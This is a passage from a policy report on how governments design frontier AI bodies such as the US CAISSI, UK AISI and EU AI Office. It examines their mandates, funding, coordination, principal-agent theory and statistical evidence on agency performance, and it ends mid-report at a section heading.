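# How to design public bodies for frontier AI: mandates, funding and coordination

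## What frontier AI bodies do and how their design can differ

Since 2023 the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan, Canada and several other governments have set up public bodies to deal with frontier AI, the most capable artificial intelligence systems. A frontier AI body is a public or publicly chartered organisation whose job is to test, regulate, research or build these systems. Most of these bodies are small and young. People who find them disappointing tend to blame a lack of coordination between the offices that share responsibility, funding that arrives a year or so at a time, and the placement of the work in agencies that exist for some other purpose. These are three separate causal claims. Together they are plausible, but checking them requires first settling what the bodies do, how they differ and what would count as doing badly.

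### The work

The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, prepared for the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023, defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of "today's most advanced models". Under this definition, a model can be at the frontier one year and well behind it the next. Laws need a fixed threshold, and the most common one, according to Third Way's *What are frontier AI models*, is the amount of computation used in training. The terms also vary. A 2023 US executive order covered "dual-use foundation models", while the EU's AI Act refers to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". These terms concern the same problem but are not synonyms, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, so two bodies that both work on frontier AI can cover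 somewhat different models.

The most common job is model evaluation, which means running structured tests of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. An evaluation might test whether a model can find and exploit a software flaw, or whether a user can get it to help with a pathogen. Enforcing rules is a separate job, in which a body demands documents, orders changes and imposes fines, and must be ready to defend each step in court. Other public organisations research or build AI themselves. For example, the Genesis Mission, which appears on the US government's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, brings together 15 federal agencies, companies, universities and the Department of Energy's national laboratories to apply AI to science.

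This report refers throughout to three bodies. The US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is a testing unit of the Commerce Department. It opened in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and took its present name in October 2026; "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation inside government that tests leading models before release, informs policymakers and funds outside research. The EU AI Office, founded in 2024 as part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and can seek fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover.

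ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) draws a comparison with the US road safety agency, which crash-tests cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national standards. A car design stays on sale for years, so even a slow test is useful. Frontier models change within months, while a US agency begins preparing its budget request more than a year before the money arrives. UK AISI evaluated more than 30 frontier models in its first two years and found abilities rising quickly in cyber security, in help with chemistry and biology, and in work without supervision, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*.

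AI companies most want to hire the same people who can design such tests, and they pay far more than ordinary civil-service salaries. The companies also own the models, so nobody outside can examine one before release unless the developer agrees or a law compels it. In the US, companies share details with CAISSI voluntarily. The White House finalised a framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but it is also voluntary, and the administration had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. The EU AI Office can demand information by law, though its powers over providers depend on the models they put on the European market.

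### The design choices

In *Foundations for the Future*, Stix (2021) sorted the design of public AI institutions by purpose (what the institution is for), geography (whose territory or membership it covers) and capacity (what people and equipment it has). Stix listed four possible roles under purpose: coordinator, analyser, developer and investigator. A finer list is more useful for a body inside a government, and the first item on it is the mandate. A dedicated mandate is a legal or formal duty that makes one task the body's main purpose. A general-purpose agency has a mission broader than the AI task or different from it. An example is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency in which the US centre began. According to a House Science Committee hearing document (2026), NIST's mission is to promote American innovation and industrial competitiveness.

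Frontier AI bodies also differ in their legal basis. If a legislature creates a body by statute, a minister or president cannot abolish it alone. A body without a statutory basis can change quickly. In June 2025, the Commerce Secretary turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation through an announcement, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes the department's new description of the body as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and joint research. This flexibility can be useful, since a statute that fits the technology of one year may fit badly three years later.

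A host agency is the larger department or agency that contains a smaller body and controls its staff, budget or publications. A host can lend a new office lawyers, laboratories and a reputation, but it can also hinder its work. In October 2026 the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, and one official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department as the reason, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. UK AISI has changed hosts. Its Frontier AI Trends Report page places the AI Security Institute in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, while its current official page places it in the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government.

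A body's powers and pay rules determine how far it can overcome the obstacles of access and recruitment. Pay rules cover both salaries and special authority to hire outside the normal process. NIST has such authority for critical technical experts, and a bill before Congress would extend it through 2035, according to congress.wiki's summary of the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

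People designing these bodies tend to neglect who must act on the findings. UK AISI's stated mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks. This is an advisory mission, and ministers are free not to act on advice. An enforcer can act on its own findings. Under intermediate arrangements, a named official has to respond by a deadline, or a developer has agreed to fix what the testers find.

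The question of whether to adapt an old agency or start a new one underlies all of these choices. Stix argued that creating a new institution might be quicker, cheaper and more effective than restructuring an existing one, which takes effort and goodwill. Stix also argued that institutions are hard to change once they exist, so early decisions about them constrain later policy. This second point weakens the case for a new body, because if nobody can forecast what AI governance will need in ten years, the body may be designed for the wrong purpose. Stix made both points as general reasoning about institutions, before CAISI, UK AISI or the EU AI Office existed.

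### How the money works

Funding has a source, an amount and a duration, and most of the terms for duration are American. In the US, a programme normally needs two laws: an authorisation, which creates an agency or programme or defines what it may do, and an appropriation, which gives it money. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno, 2023) explains that an authorisation provides no funding by itself. If it names a sum, such as millions for an AI centre, the sum is only a recommendation and, under congressional rules, a ceiling. Congress can also fund a programme whose authorisation has lapsed, because the two-step order is a rule of the House and Senate, not of the Constitution.

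Authorisations may be permanent or temporary. The US budget director told Congress in 1965 that about 95% of programmes, excluding one-time projects, had long-term or indefinite authorisation at the end of the Second World War. By 1965, nearly a third of the budget depended on yearly renewal. Committees had shortened the terms partly to gain influence over agencies and review them more closely.

*Appropriations Duration of Availability* (Aherne, 2024) describes three types of US appropriation, which differ in how long the money is available. One-year money is the default. An agency can make new commitments with it until the fiscal year ends on 30 September, and can still pay bills on those commitments afterwards. Multi-year money is available for a longer stated period. For example, money first available in fiscal year 2024 and open until September 2025 is two-year money. No-year money is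 available until the agency has spent it.

Two-year money gives an agency two years to spend an appropriation. It also gives some shelter during a funding gap, the period when old money has expired, no new appropriation exists and the affected activities usually have to shut down. But Congress often votes such money every year, each batch with its own two-year life, so the agency still doesn't know next year's amount. An advance appropriation comes closer to settling that amount. The GAO (2005), the audit office of Congress, defines it in its budget glossary as money in an appropriation act that becomes available one or more fiscal years after the year the act covers. "Multi-year funding" in the broad sense covers any money that a government has promised, or made legally available, for more than one budget year, so it matters a good deal which kind a proposal calls for.

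Custom and procedure both make it harder for a small expert office to get funding that lasts more than a year. Congress tends to provide longer-lived funds for things like construction and annual funds for things like salaries, and a testing body spends its money largely on salaries. House and Senate precedents also treat multi-year and no-year appropriations as out of order unless existing law authorises them. Congress still includes them fairly often, but a body with no statute of its own has to rely on whatever its host's statutes allow.

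When Congress has not finished the regular spending bills, it passes a stopgap law called a continuing resolution, which mostly holds agencies at last year's funding level. As of 5 December 2026, the US government is running on one that expires on 11 December. In late November, the House had passed three of the twelve regular bills and the Senate none, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, judged another stopgap the most likely outcome, with the year's third funding lapse as the alternative. Last year's level is tolerable for an agency that does roughly what it did last year, but it gives a new office no extra money to carry out plans to double its staff. Congress can write exceptions, called anomalies, into the stopgap, but an office of a few dozen people competes for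 them with missile defence and firefighting.

The UK and the EU plan their budgets over longer periods. In the UK, Treasury spending reviews set departments' budgets for several years. The 2025 review fixed day-to-day spending for three years, to 2028–29, and capital spending for four. Parliament still votes the money annually, and the government can revise the plan. In October 2026 it promised UK AISI an additional £120 million, as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported. The EU works within a seven-year financial framework, currently 2021 to 2027, which caps each broad category of spending, and its institutions agree an annual budget under the caps. This gives stability, but the plan can predate the work it funds. The EU settled the current framework in 2020, before the Commission proposed the AI Act, which the AI Office now enforces, in April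 2021.

A body can also charge the companies it regulates a user fee to fund its work. Fees make the body less dependent on the yearly budget vote only to the extent that the law lets it keep and spend them, and they tie its income to the companies it supervises.

### The three alleged faults

Coordination is weak when two or more offices hold parts of the same task and none of them can settle a disagreement or oblige the others to act. The testable claim is that such offices duplicate work, leave gaps or lose time waiting for one another, and would do better under a single lead office with the same staff and money. The number of offices is not enough to establish this claim. President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which is supposed to coordinate federal work on AI, has four leaders, drawn from national intelligence, the Federal Trade Commission, the Department of War and the federal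 personnel office, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. This arrangement could split responsibility or resolve such a split, depending on whether one of the leaders can break a tie. Coordination can also cause delay. Stix observed that the more members a coordinating institution has, the more time it may spend on mutual understanding before anyone acts.

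A body that cannot count on money beyond the current year or stopgap is said to hire more slowly, lose more people and avoid more long projects than one that receives the same total over several years. Because the claim compares equal totals, it has to be separated from complaints that a body receives too little. ABC News puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, puts the centre's operating budget at $15 million and considers even that too little for its assigned tasks. A body that small might struggle even if Congress guaranteed the money for a decade.

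The claim about general-purpose agencies is that they put their older mission first when it competes with AI work for posts, money or senior staff's attention, so the AI work suffers more than it would in a body with a dedicated mandate. The claim would be supported if a host agency moved staff away from AI work or held back publications for its own reasons. It would be weakened if an AI office achieved more by using the host's laboratories and legal authority than a new body could have achieved alone.

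The three faults are hard to tell apart because they often occur together. The problems blamed on each could also come from too little money, no legal power to obtain models, or a government that does not want the work done, so a case for redesign needs evidence that the design caused them.

### What counts as underperformance

A frontier AI body can be judged by four tests. Did it do the tasks that its mandate or its government set? Did it keep its staff, including its leaders? Did someone with authority use its findings in a decision? Did it survive a change of government?

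A public body for frontier AI can be judged by the tasks it completes, the staff it loses, the use made of its findings and whether it survives, and it can pass any of these tests and fail the others. Completed tasks are the easiest to count but also the easiest to inflate, because a body with a short list will finish more of it. Staff losses need a baseline, since an office that borrows researchers from universities for two years expects to lose them. The use of findings is the most important test and the hardest to observe. If a developer repairs a safeguard before release because a government tester broke it, the public may never hear of it, and CAISSI has stopped publishing its research altogether. Survival should be judged by whether the body's function continues. The US centre has had three names in three years, but that alone shows little about whether its testing went on. Survival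 also doesn't prove merit, as governments keep some useless offices for decades and an elected government is entitled to close one.

Evidence on these design choices comes from five kinds of source, each with limits. Theory can explain why a design should have an effect and under what conditions, but not how large the effect is. Statistical studies can estimate the size by comparing many agencies, but governments do not assign mandates and budgets at random, and few of the agencies studied resemble an AI testing office. Case histories can trace how a design decision led to a failure, though writers choose cases whose outcome they already know. Auditors see internal records and can establish whether an agency met its deadlines, but assessing whether the deadlines were worth meeting is usually outside their brief. Observing the current bodies is the most direct method but provides the least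 evidence, because there are only three, with about three years of history, and they differ in powers, budget and political system all at once.

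## Theory: why older missions, short budgets and shared responsibility weaken an agency

Economists and political scientists worked out the reasoning behind all three complaints long before any government had an AI testing office. Most of it starts from the principal-agent problem. A principal, such as a legislature, relies on an agent, such as an agency, for work it has neither the time nor the knowledge to do. The agent has its own interests and knows more about the work than the principal can check. The political scientist Terry Moe, in *Power and Political Institutions* (2005), describes the standard remedy as rules, incentives and monitoring that align the agent's interests with the principal's. An older mission and shared responsibility both distort what the agent does, whereas with short budgets the principal is the unreliable party.

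### Older missions

James Q. Wilson (1989), drawing on studies of the US military, the CIA, the Forest Service, the Postal Service and public schools, argued that each agency builds its own culture around its critical tasks, the ones it most needs to get right. People in the agency learn from these tasks what good work looks like. When a new task is added later, the culture has already formed without it. Managers know how to judge the older work because many of them were promoted for doing it, and the agency's outside clients keep asking for that work. The new task can therefore lose out to older work for years even if nobody in the agency opposes it.

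Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model a related problem mathematically. Their opening example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. This might make teachers work harder but also shift their effort from things the test doesn't measure, such as curiosity and creative thinking, to the basic skills it covers.

In a simple version of the model, an agent divides effort between two tasks, t₁ and t₂, at a personal cost C(t₁ + t₂) that depends only on the total. The principal pays a fixed sum, plus a rate α₁ for measured results on one task and α₂ on the other. The agent will do some of both only if an extra hour earns the same on each, so α₁ = α₂ = C′(t₁ + t₂). If the rates differed, the agent would put all the effort into the better-paid task. If nobody can measure the second task, the principal can't pay for results on it, so α₂ is in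 effect zero and any positive α₁ draws all the effort to the first task. If the second task is essential, the best contract is therefore a flat salary with no bonus. This holds only if people will do some work without a bonus and divide it as the principal asks.

The model applies to agencies only by analogy, because legislatures don't pay them by the piece but reward them with bigger budgets, praise and easier hearings. A standards agency can count the standards it publishes, but the best result of a dangerous-capability test may be preventing an accident, which is harder to count. If legislators base budgets on what they can count, a host agency's managers have good reason to favour the older work, even if they think the AI work matters more.

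A much simpler calculation shows how strongly a moderate preference can affect staffing. Suppose a host has 10 staff and assigns x to its old task and y to a frontier AI task. Output on each task is the square root of the number of staff, so each extra person adds less than the one before. The managers value old output three times as highly as frontier output, so they maximise 3√x + √y. The total is highest when one more person would add the same value on either task, which means 3/(2√x) = 1/(2√y), or x = 9y. They therefore assign 9 people to the old task and 1 to the frontier task. If they valued the two equally, they would assign 5 to each. Extra money doesn't change the ratio. With 20 staff they would assign 18 and 2, and the host would need 50 staff to have 5 working on frontier AI.

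A ring-fence, meaning a rule that reserves staff or money for one purpose, overrides this choice.

| Staff on old and frontier tasks | Old output | Frontier output | Value to the host's managers | Value if both tasks count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 (no ring-fence) | 3.00 | 1.00 | 10.00 | 4.00 |
| 7 and 3 | 2.65 | 1.73 | 9.67 | 4.38 |
| 5 and 5 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 8.94 | 4.47 |

If the legislature values the tasks equally, reserving three posts achieves 80% of the possible gain and only very slightly reduces the total value as the managers measure it. If it shares the managers' three-to-one preference, reserving five posts loses about a tenth of the total value. The case for a ring-fence therefore depends on a judgement, separate from this arithmetic, that the host's priorities are wrong.

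Managers can also follow a headcount rule but defeat its purpose by filling the five posts with their weakest people, borrowing the testers for other work, or leaving them waiting for the host's lawyers and computers. Teachers rewarded for test scores can likewise raise the scores while neglecting what the tests don't measure. A separate body with a dedicated mandate goes further than a ring-fence, because its director has no older task to favour. Holmstrom and Milgrom's work on job design offers some support for separation. When a principal divides many tasks between two identical workers who put in different amounts of effort, it is best to give one worker the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the hardest. But a dedicated mandate doesn't remove the measurement problem, because a frontier AI body can count the models it has evaluated more easily than it can show that it looked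 for the right dangers.

The best argument for a host is that the old and new tasks may help each other. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, rewarding one task does damage because the two compete for effort. If doing one makes the other easier, rewarding the measured task also encourages the unmeasured one. In the staff example, suppose the host's laboratories, lawyers and reputation double what each frontier tester achieves. Frontier output becomes 2√y, the managers find the work more worthwhile, and they assign about three people to it without any ring-fence. Those three produce about 3.5, compared with 2.24 from five people in a separate office without such support. The host does better than the separate office once its support makes testers about one and a half times as productive. Nobody has measured that multiplier for AI testing, and it probably differs between types of work, such as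 classified cyber testing and the study of chatbots' effects on users.

A host can also protect an agency politically. In a 1989 chapter on the politics of agency structure, quoted in Wikisum's *Moe*, Moe observed that groups who win a new agency try to secure it "a safe location in the scheme of government". A small office in a large department popular with legislators is a less obvious target than an office with its own line in the budget.

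Dedicated bodies are also prone to capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. A broad agency deals with many industries, but a frontier AI body deals with a handful of companies that control its access to models and offer its staff their most lucrative next jobs. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) discusses the argument that splitting authority makes capture more expensive, because an interest group has more agencies to lobby. Suppose a company would gain 5 from a weaker rule and can win over each agency at a cost of 3. It will lobby if it needs to win over only one agency, but not if it needs both, at a cost of 6. If either agency can block the rule, however, the company needs only one and can choose which to lobby. Capture can also come from within government, since a minister may prefer test results that suit the government.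 The political theorist Samuel Bagg proposes design principles against capture from both public and private sources.

If critics of placing AI work inside a general-purpose agency are right, the agency's AI posts should stay vacant longer than its other posts, and should fill faster once the AI work is ring-fenced or moved to a separate office. If defenders of the arrangement are right, newly separated offices should spend their first years rebuilding legal and technical support, and single-industry regulators should side with their industry more often than broad regulators do.

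### Short budgets

A commitment is credible if the person who makes it will still want to keep it when the time comes, or if someone else can enforce it. A firm that signs a five-year lease makes a credible commitment because the landlord can sue. A legislature that announces five years of funding usually doesn't, because next year's members may have other priorities and can vote for less. In a 2005 article, Moe argues that one reason many political bargains fail is that elections can change who holds power, which makes it hard to reach credible and enforceable agreements.

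Take a test facility that costs 10 to build and returns benefits worth 4 a year for five years. With certain funding the benefits add up to 20, twice the cost. Now suppose that its funding survives each year with probability 0.7, and that once the money stops it never returns. The chance that the facility operates in the first year is 0.7, in the second 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and in the fifth about 0.17. The expected benefits are

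4 × (0.7 + 0.49 + 0.343 + 0.240 + 0.168) ≈ 7.8.

This is less than 10, so a careful director doesn't build the facility, even though it would be equally useful in either case.

With a survival rate of 0.9, the expected benefits are 14.7, and the facility is worth building at any rate above about 0.78. Annual votes therefore do little harm to a programme that everyone expects to continue. Even a short guarantee can change the decision. At the original survival rate, if the first year's money is certain and the risk starts in the second, the expected benefits rise to 11.1, which is just enough to justify building. With three certain years, they reach 16.8.

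A body with uncertain funding still takes on work. Suppose that, instead of the facility, it can rent computing time for 2 a year, gain benefits of 3 a year, and stop when the money stops. If funding is certain for five years, renting yields a net gain of 5, half of what the facility would yield. If funding has only a 0.7 chance of surviving each year, renting still gains about 1.9 while the facility loses 2.2, so the director rents. The body looks busy from outside, but its short budget has kept it from proposing projects like the facility.

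The risk of closure also makes hiring less worthwhile, because the body spends months on recruitment, security checks and training before it gets much useful work from a new evaluator. Candidates take a risk too, since at an annual survival rate of 0.7, a three-year research project has about a one in three chance of being finished. Someone who would lose half a year's pay if the office closed needs roughly 15% more salary to cover a 30% chance of closure, and a cautious person needs more. An office on civil-service pay scales usually can't offer this, so the candidates with the best alternatives are likely to be the first to decline. A large host can reduce the risk by promising its AI staff other work if the programme ends, which is another advantage of having a host.

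Governments can make a funding promise more credible by changing what happens when legislators don't act. An annual appropriation ends unless Congress passes another law, whereas an advance appropriation arrives unless Congress passes a law to cancel it. Opponents of an advance appropriation therefore have to find the votes to stop it, although a determined majority can get its way under either arrangement.

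The case for annual budgets starts with the difficulty of measuring results. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that when a principal can't measure performance well enough to pay for it, the principal should place tighter limits on what else the agent may do. They suggested that the rigid rules of bureaucracies may be a sensible response to poor measurement. By the same logic, legislators who can't tell a good AI evaluation from a bad one should keep close control of the agency's funding. An annual vote lets them question the agency and cut its budget without proving misconduct. An agency with five years of guaranteed funding could spend three years on a testing method that new models have already made useless.

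The facility example can also support this side. Suppose the 30% yearly risk is the chance that AI changes so much that the facility becomes useless. Then 7.8 is its true expected value, the director is right not to build, and guaranteed funding would encourage a project that loses 2.2 on average. A funding promise can remove political risk but not technical risk. Because frontier AI changes within months, technical risk may be a large share of the total for specialised equipment. That share is probably smaller for skilled people, who can learn new methods, so the theoretical case for multi-year money is stronger for salaries than for hardware. As described earlier, Congress tends to provide multi-year money more readily for hardware.

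Annual votes make an agency accountable only if legislators use them to review its work, and Moe doubted that they do. In the 1989 chapter, as Wikisum quotes it, he called serious oversight of policy "time-consuming, costly, and difficult to do well", and argued that legislators prefer to intervene on particular matters that their supporters care about. If he was right, a yearly budget exposes an agency to individual members' demands without much scrutiny of its work.

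If supporters of multi-year funding are right, it should help staffing and long projects most where renewal was in doubt. Supporters of annual control should expect agencies with secure funding to be slower to drop failing projects and less responsive to their overseers. Both sides should expect little change where renewal was already almost certain.

### Shared responsibility

Overlap is normal in government. The average US law delegates to almost three executive agencies, according to *When we walk in the White House, we’re joined at the hip*, and most policymaking between agencies is voluntary. Freeman and Rossi prefer the term "shared regulatory space" to "redundancy" because the arrangements vary considerably. Two agencies may have essentially the same job, as the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission do in enforcing competition law. Several may do related jobs side by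 side, as fifteen federal agencies did in food safety. Agencies with different missions may have to cooperate on one task, as land managers and border police do along the US border. Or several agencies may each have to approve a project, such as a power line across federal land, so any one of them can stop it.

Freeman and Rossi warn that in all these cases agencies may shirk their duties and blame one another when a programme fails. A common cause is what economists call free-riding, or leaving others to pay for something that also benefits you. Suppose a safety check costs 6 and is worth 10 to the public. An agency with sole responsibility gets credit for the full 10, so it runs the check. If two agencies share responsibility, each gets credit worth 5 no matter which one runs the check. Neither will pay 6 for credit worth 5, so the check doesn't happen.

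An agency would run a cheaper check, costing 4, if it knew that the other wouldn't, but it would rather let the other pay. If the agencies behave alike and can't communicate, the stable outcome is for each to run the check one time in five. An agency then gains 1 by acting (5 minus 4) and expects to gain 1 by waiting (one-fifth of 5), so neither has a reason to change. The check goes undone 64% of the time and is done twice 4% of the time, so the same arrangement can produce both gaps and duplication. A telephone call to settle whose turn it is would be enough for this check. For the expensive one, the agencies need an agreement to pay 3 each, or someone who can order one of them to act.

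Similarly, an office can have a reason to withhold information, because others have less need to consult it once they know what it knows. Freeman and Rossi list working with partial information among the costs of fragmented authority. In frontier AI, one office might discover that a model can write working malware while another learns that a hostile group is trying to steal that model. The government should act on the two facts together, even though it might reasonably do nothing about either one alone.

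In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, it is never optimal to make two people jointly responsible for the same task. Rewarding people for results exposes them to luck, and they require compensation for that risk. Joint responsibility means paying that compensation twice. The proof assumes two identical workers whose efforts are interchangeable, whereas Freeman and Rossi's case for keeping several agencies relies on the agencies having different expertise, powers and points of view. Whether to share responsibility for frontier AI therefore depends on how much of the work needs, for example, both an intelligence agency's secrets and a testing laboratory's methods, and how much one office could do alone.

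Mergers are a less complete answer than they look. The US government combined the work of more than forty agencies in the Department of Homeland Security after the attacks of September 2001, and Freeman and Rossi report that disputes over jurisdiction continued. A merger, they argue, may simply turn a problem between agencies into a problem inside one. They recommend better coordination instead, using tools of increasing strength:

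- **Consultation.** A law may allow one agency to consult another, require it to, or require the other's agreement. Freeman and Rossi would add a duty to respond in writing and would start consultation before the lead agency has settled its position.
- **Written agreements.** Agencies can divide work and share staff through memoranda of understanding. These are quick and flexible, but courts generally can't enforce them. Freeman and Rossi want progress measures, expiry dates and publication of the important ones.
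- **Joint rules.** Two agencies can write a binding rule together. This is slow, but the result is public and hard to undo.
- **A central coordinator.** Where agencies are in serious conflict or refuse to cooperate, somebody above them, in the US usually the White House, has to settle the matter.

Their most encouraging example is a joint rule on vehicle emissions and fuel economy. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the road safety agency formed shared technical teams, pooled data and examined each other's cost models. The road safety agency revised its model in light of EPA research, but each agency kept its own. Two AI testing offices could likewise share data and check each other's methods without giving up independent judgement.

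Coordination takes staff time, and Freeman and Rossi want governments to budget for it and track its costs. ACUS, the federal body that studies administrative procedure, based a formal recommendation on their work. But *Congress's Agency Coordination* (Shah 2018) argues that writing coordination duties into law may make accountability to the president less clear. Biber (2012), replying to Freeman and Rossi, sees the balance between combining and dividing decisions as a permanent problem.

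Duplication can also be useful. Freeman and Rossi trace this argument to the political scientist Martin Landau, who defended overlap in public administration in 1969, and to Michael Ting, who showed in 2003 how duplicate agencies can help a principal whose agents do not share its goals. In the simplest version, a second tester catches some of the flaws the first one misses. If one tester misses a dangerous flaw 20% of the time, two independent testers both miss it only 4% of the time. But testers who use the same methods tend to miss the same flaws, and each may be less careful because the other exists. Even if their errors remain independent, a rise in each tester's miss rate from 20% to 45% means the pair misses about 20% of flaws, the same as one careful tester at half the cost.

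If split responsibility is what weakens agencies, giving one office the power to settle disputes should help even without extra staff or money. Those who defend overlap should expect a second tester to find serious problems that the first missed, if it uses different methods and is accountable for its own results. Freeman and Rossi's position implies that agencies that coordinate under a deadline, with an arbiter, should achieve most of what they would by merging.

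### Agencies that opponents helped to design

The three faults are harder to cure because not all of them are mistakes. Moe argued in a 1989 chapter that American agencies are often weak because people wanted them to be. Wikisum quotes him as writing that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective". Interest groups that fight over a law also fight over the structure of the agency that will carry it out. The winning side usually has to compromise, and the losers use the compromise to ask for an agency that works badly. They want procedures that let them appeal and cause delay, and arrangements that let politicians interfere in the agency's work.

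The winners add constraints too, because they may lose the next election. To protect the agency from future opponents, they write detailed rules about its mandate and procedures, staff it with professionals instead of political appointees, and give courts a larger role. These protections make the agency harder to subvert but also harder to adapt. Presidents, who want central control, then add a layer of their own. Moe's 2005 article explains that the stakes are high because the losers in a democracy have to live under the institution the winners create, whereas a person who would lose from a market deal can refuse it.

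Freeman and Rossi, drawing on other scholars of Congress, give a more favourable explanation of shared powers, which is that splitting responsibility may be the only way to get a rule at all. For example, lawmakers might accept any rule between 4 and 7 on a strictness scale from 0 to 10, while one existing agency would choose 9 and another would choose 2. Lawmakers would reject a bill that gave the job to either agency alone, but a bill that requires the two to agree can pass because they may settle near the middle. Freeman and Rossi also allow that powers may be shared because committees want work for the agencies they oversee, or by accident, as successive laws add new duties to old ones. Congress may welcome later attempts to tidy up an accidental split, but it will probably resist them where the split serves its members.

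Scholars interpret the division of responsibility for US workplace safety differently. Moe described a fragmented structure that business groups had imposed through political compromise. In the same system, one agency sets and enforces standards and a separate commission hears employers' challenges, which Freeman and Rossi consider a sensible way to keep judgements impartial.

Moe's theory is also hard to test, since an agency's friends and its enemies can ask for the same feature. Both may want detailed procedures or access to the courts, so finding either in a statute doesn't show which side put it there. The theory is more useful as a warning about timing. Any bill for a dedicated AI body will face the same contest that produced the existing arrangements. If Moe was right, bodies created over strong opposition should have weak powers and many points where others can intervene. Stronger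 bodies should appear when opponents are weak or when an emergency makes opposition difficult, as with homeland security in 2001. Moe also argued that the choices made at an agency's creation normally last longer than later ones, which gives opponents a reason to accept a weak agency early, since they might have to accept a strong one if they wait.

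## Statistical studies of mandates, budgets and agency performance

There are so few frontier AI bodies to compare that the closest statistical evidence on design comes from older organisations. Political scientists have compared US agencies by the duties they combine and by how long they last. Economists have studied what happens when public money expires, arrives late or comes with unusually few restrictions. These studies estimate the size of some of the effects that theory predicts.

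### Mixed mandates and programme ratings

Carrigan (2012), in *Structured to Fail*, compared US regulators that also have other duties with agencies that only regulate or don't regulate at all. He used data from the Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART), with which the White House budget office rated nearly every federal programme between 2002 and 2008. Examiners, working with the agencies, scored each programme on its purpose, planning, management and results. Carrigan used only the results score, a rating from 0 to 100 of how far a programme had achieved its goals, which made up half the overall grade. He combined the scores of 1,062 programmes, weighted by their funding, into one score for each of 144 agencies.

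| Type of agency | Number | Average results score |
|---|---|---|
| No regulatory programmes | 95 | 56.2 |
| Only regulatory programmes | 11 | 63.3 |
| Regulatory and other programmes | 38 | 47.9 |

The mixed regulators scored nine points below the other two groups combined. If the groups were alike, a gap this large would appear by chance less than 2% of the time. Carrigan then used regressions to compare agencies that were similar in other measured respects. After he allowed for each agency's funding and political leaning, the gap was 9.5 points, with a margin of error of about seven points either way. It was the same size when he compared agencies within the same department. The Cato Institute's review of Carrigan's later book, *Structured to Fail*, puts mixed regulators 32% below pure regulators, but the drop from 63.3 to 47.9 is 24%.

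Mixed regulators scored about the same on both kinds of work, averaging 49.0 on their regulatory programmes and 48.2 on everything else. If managers had favoured an agency's older mission, one kind should have done well while the other suffered. Either the combination harmed both kinds of work or the neglect doesn't appear in the scores, which could happen if a neglected programme also had easy goals.

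Carrigan also tested the common explanation that staff with several missions lose track of what matters. In federal staff surveys from 2006 and 2008, 29% of employees at mixed regulators strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with 32% at other agencies. Allowing for this difference narrowed the gap only slightly, from 9.5 points to 8.2. Confusion about goals therefore explains a small part of the gap, unless the survey question measures confusion badly.

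Carrigan's later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), found that agencies with more programmes performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to support and restrain the same people or firms. This finding is the most directly relevant to frontier AI, because a government creates the same conflict when it asks one office both to help AI companies grow and to find dangerous faults in their products. An office that tests models and writes guidance on testing also has two tasks, but they don't conflict in the same way.

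The dissertation found mixed results for other combinations of duties. Agencies that ran research and development alongside other programmes scored 0.7 points higher than those that didn't. That difference is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the margin of error is nearly nine points either way, so a moderate harm or benefit remains possible. Agencies that ran other programmes alongside services delivered directly by federal employees scored 11 points lower. A testing centre inside a standards agency could fall into either category, since it does research and provides a service to companies and other departments. This makes the PART evidence a poor basis for predicting how such a centre would do in a general-purpose agency.

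Task difficulty is another problem with the scores. An examiner will struggle to credit an office for accidents it prevented. Some programmes also depend on people their managers don't control. Stalebrink (2009), in *National Performance Mandates and Intergovernmental Collaboration*, found that programmes scored lower when the federal government delegated money and responsibility to lower levels of government. Heinrich (2012) studied the evidence that 95 US health department programmes submitted for PART, and found a link between their ratings and how they had documented their results.

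An agency with hard tasks can therefore score low under any structure. This would distort Carrigan's comparison if mixed regulators tend to have harder tasks than other agencies. Regulation itself doesn't seem to be the difficulty, since the pure regulators scored highest, although there were only 11 of them. But Congress may combine duties because they are hard to separate, and such work is difficult whether one agency does it or several. Carrigan concluded from his study of the US offshore drilling regulator that separating related tasks can sometimes be worse than keeping them together.

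Politics also affected the ratings, or was at least correlated with them. The Bush administration ran PART, and agencies with a conservative reputation scored better. The difference between an agency with the Labor Department's reputation and one with the Interior Department's was about 11 points, more than the penalty for mixing duties. Carrigan controlled for this in his regressions, but PART scores can still reflect much besides performance.

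The study's biggest weakness is that it doesn't track any agency before and after a split. Carrigan argues that reorganisations would, if anything, have hidden part of the gap, because governments tend to break up the worst performers, which removes them from the mixed group. Even so, a gap between different agencies doesn't show that a given agency would gain 9.5 points if Congress split it.

### Which agencies last

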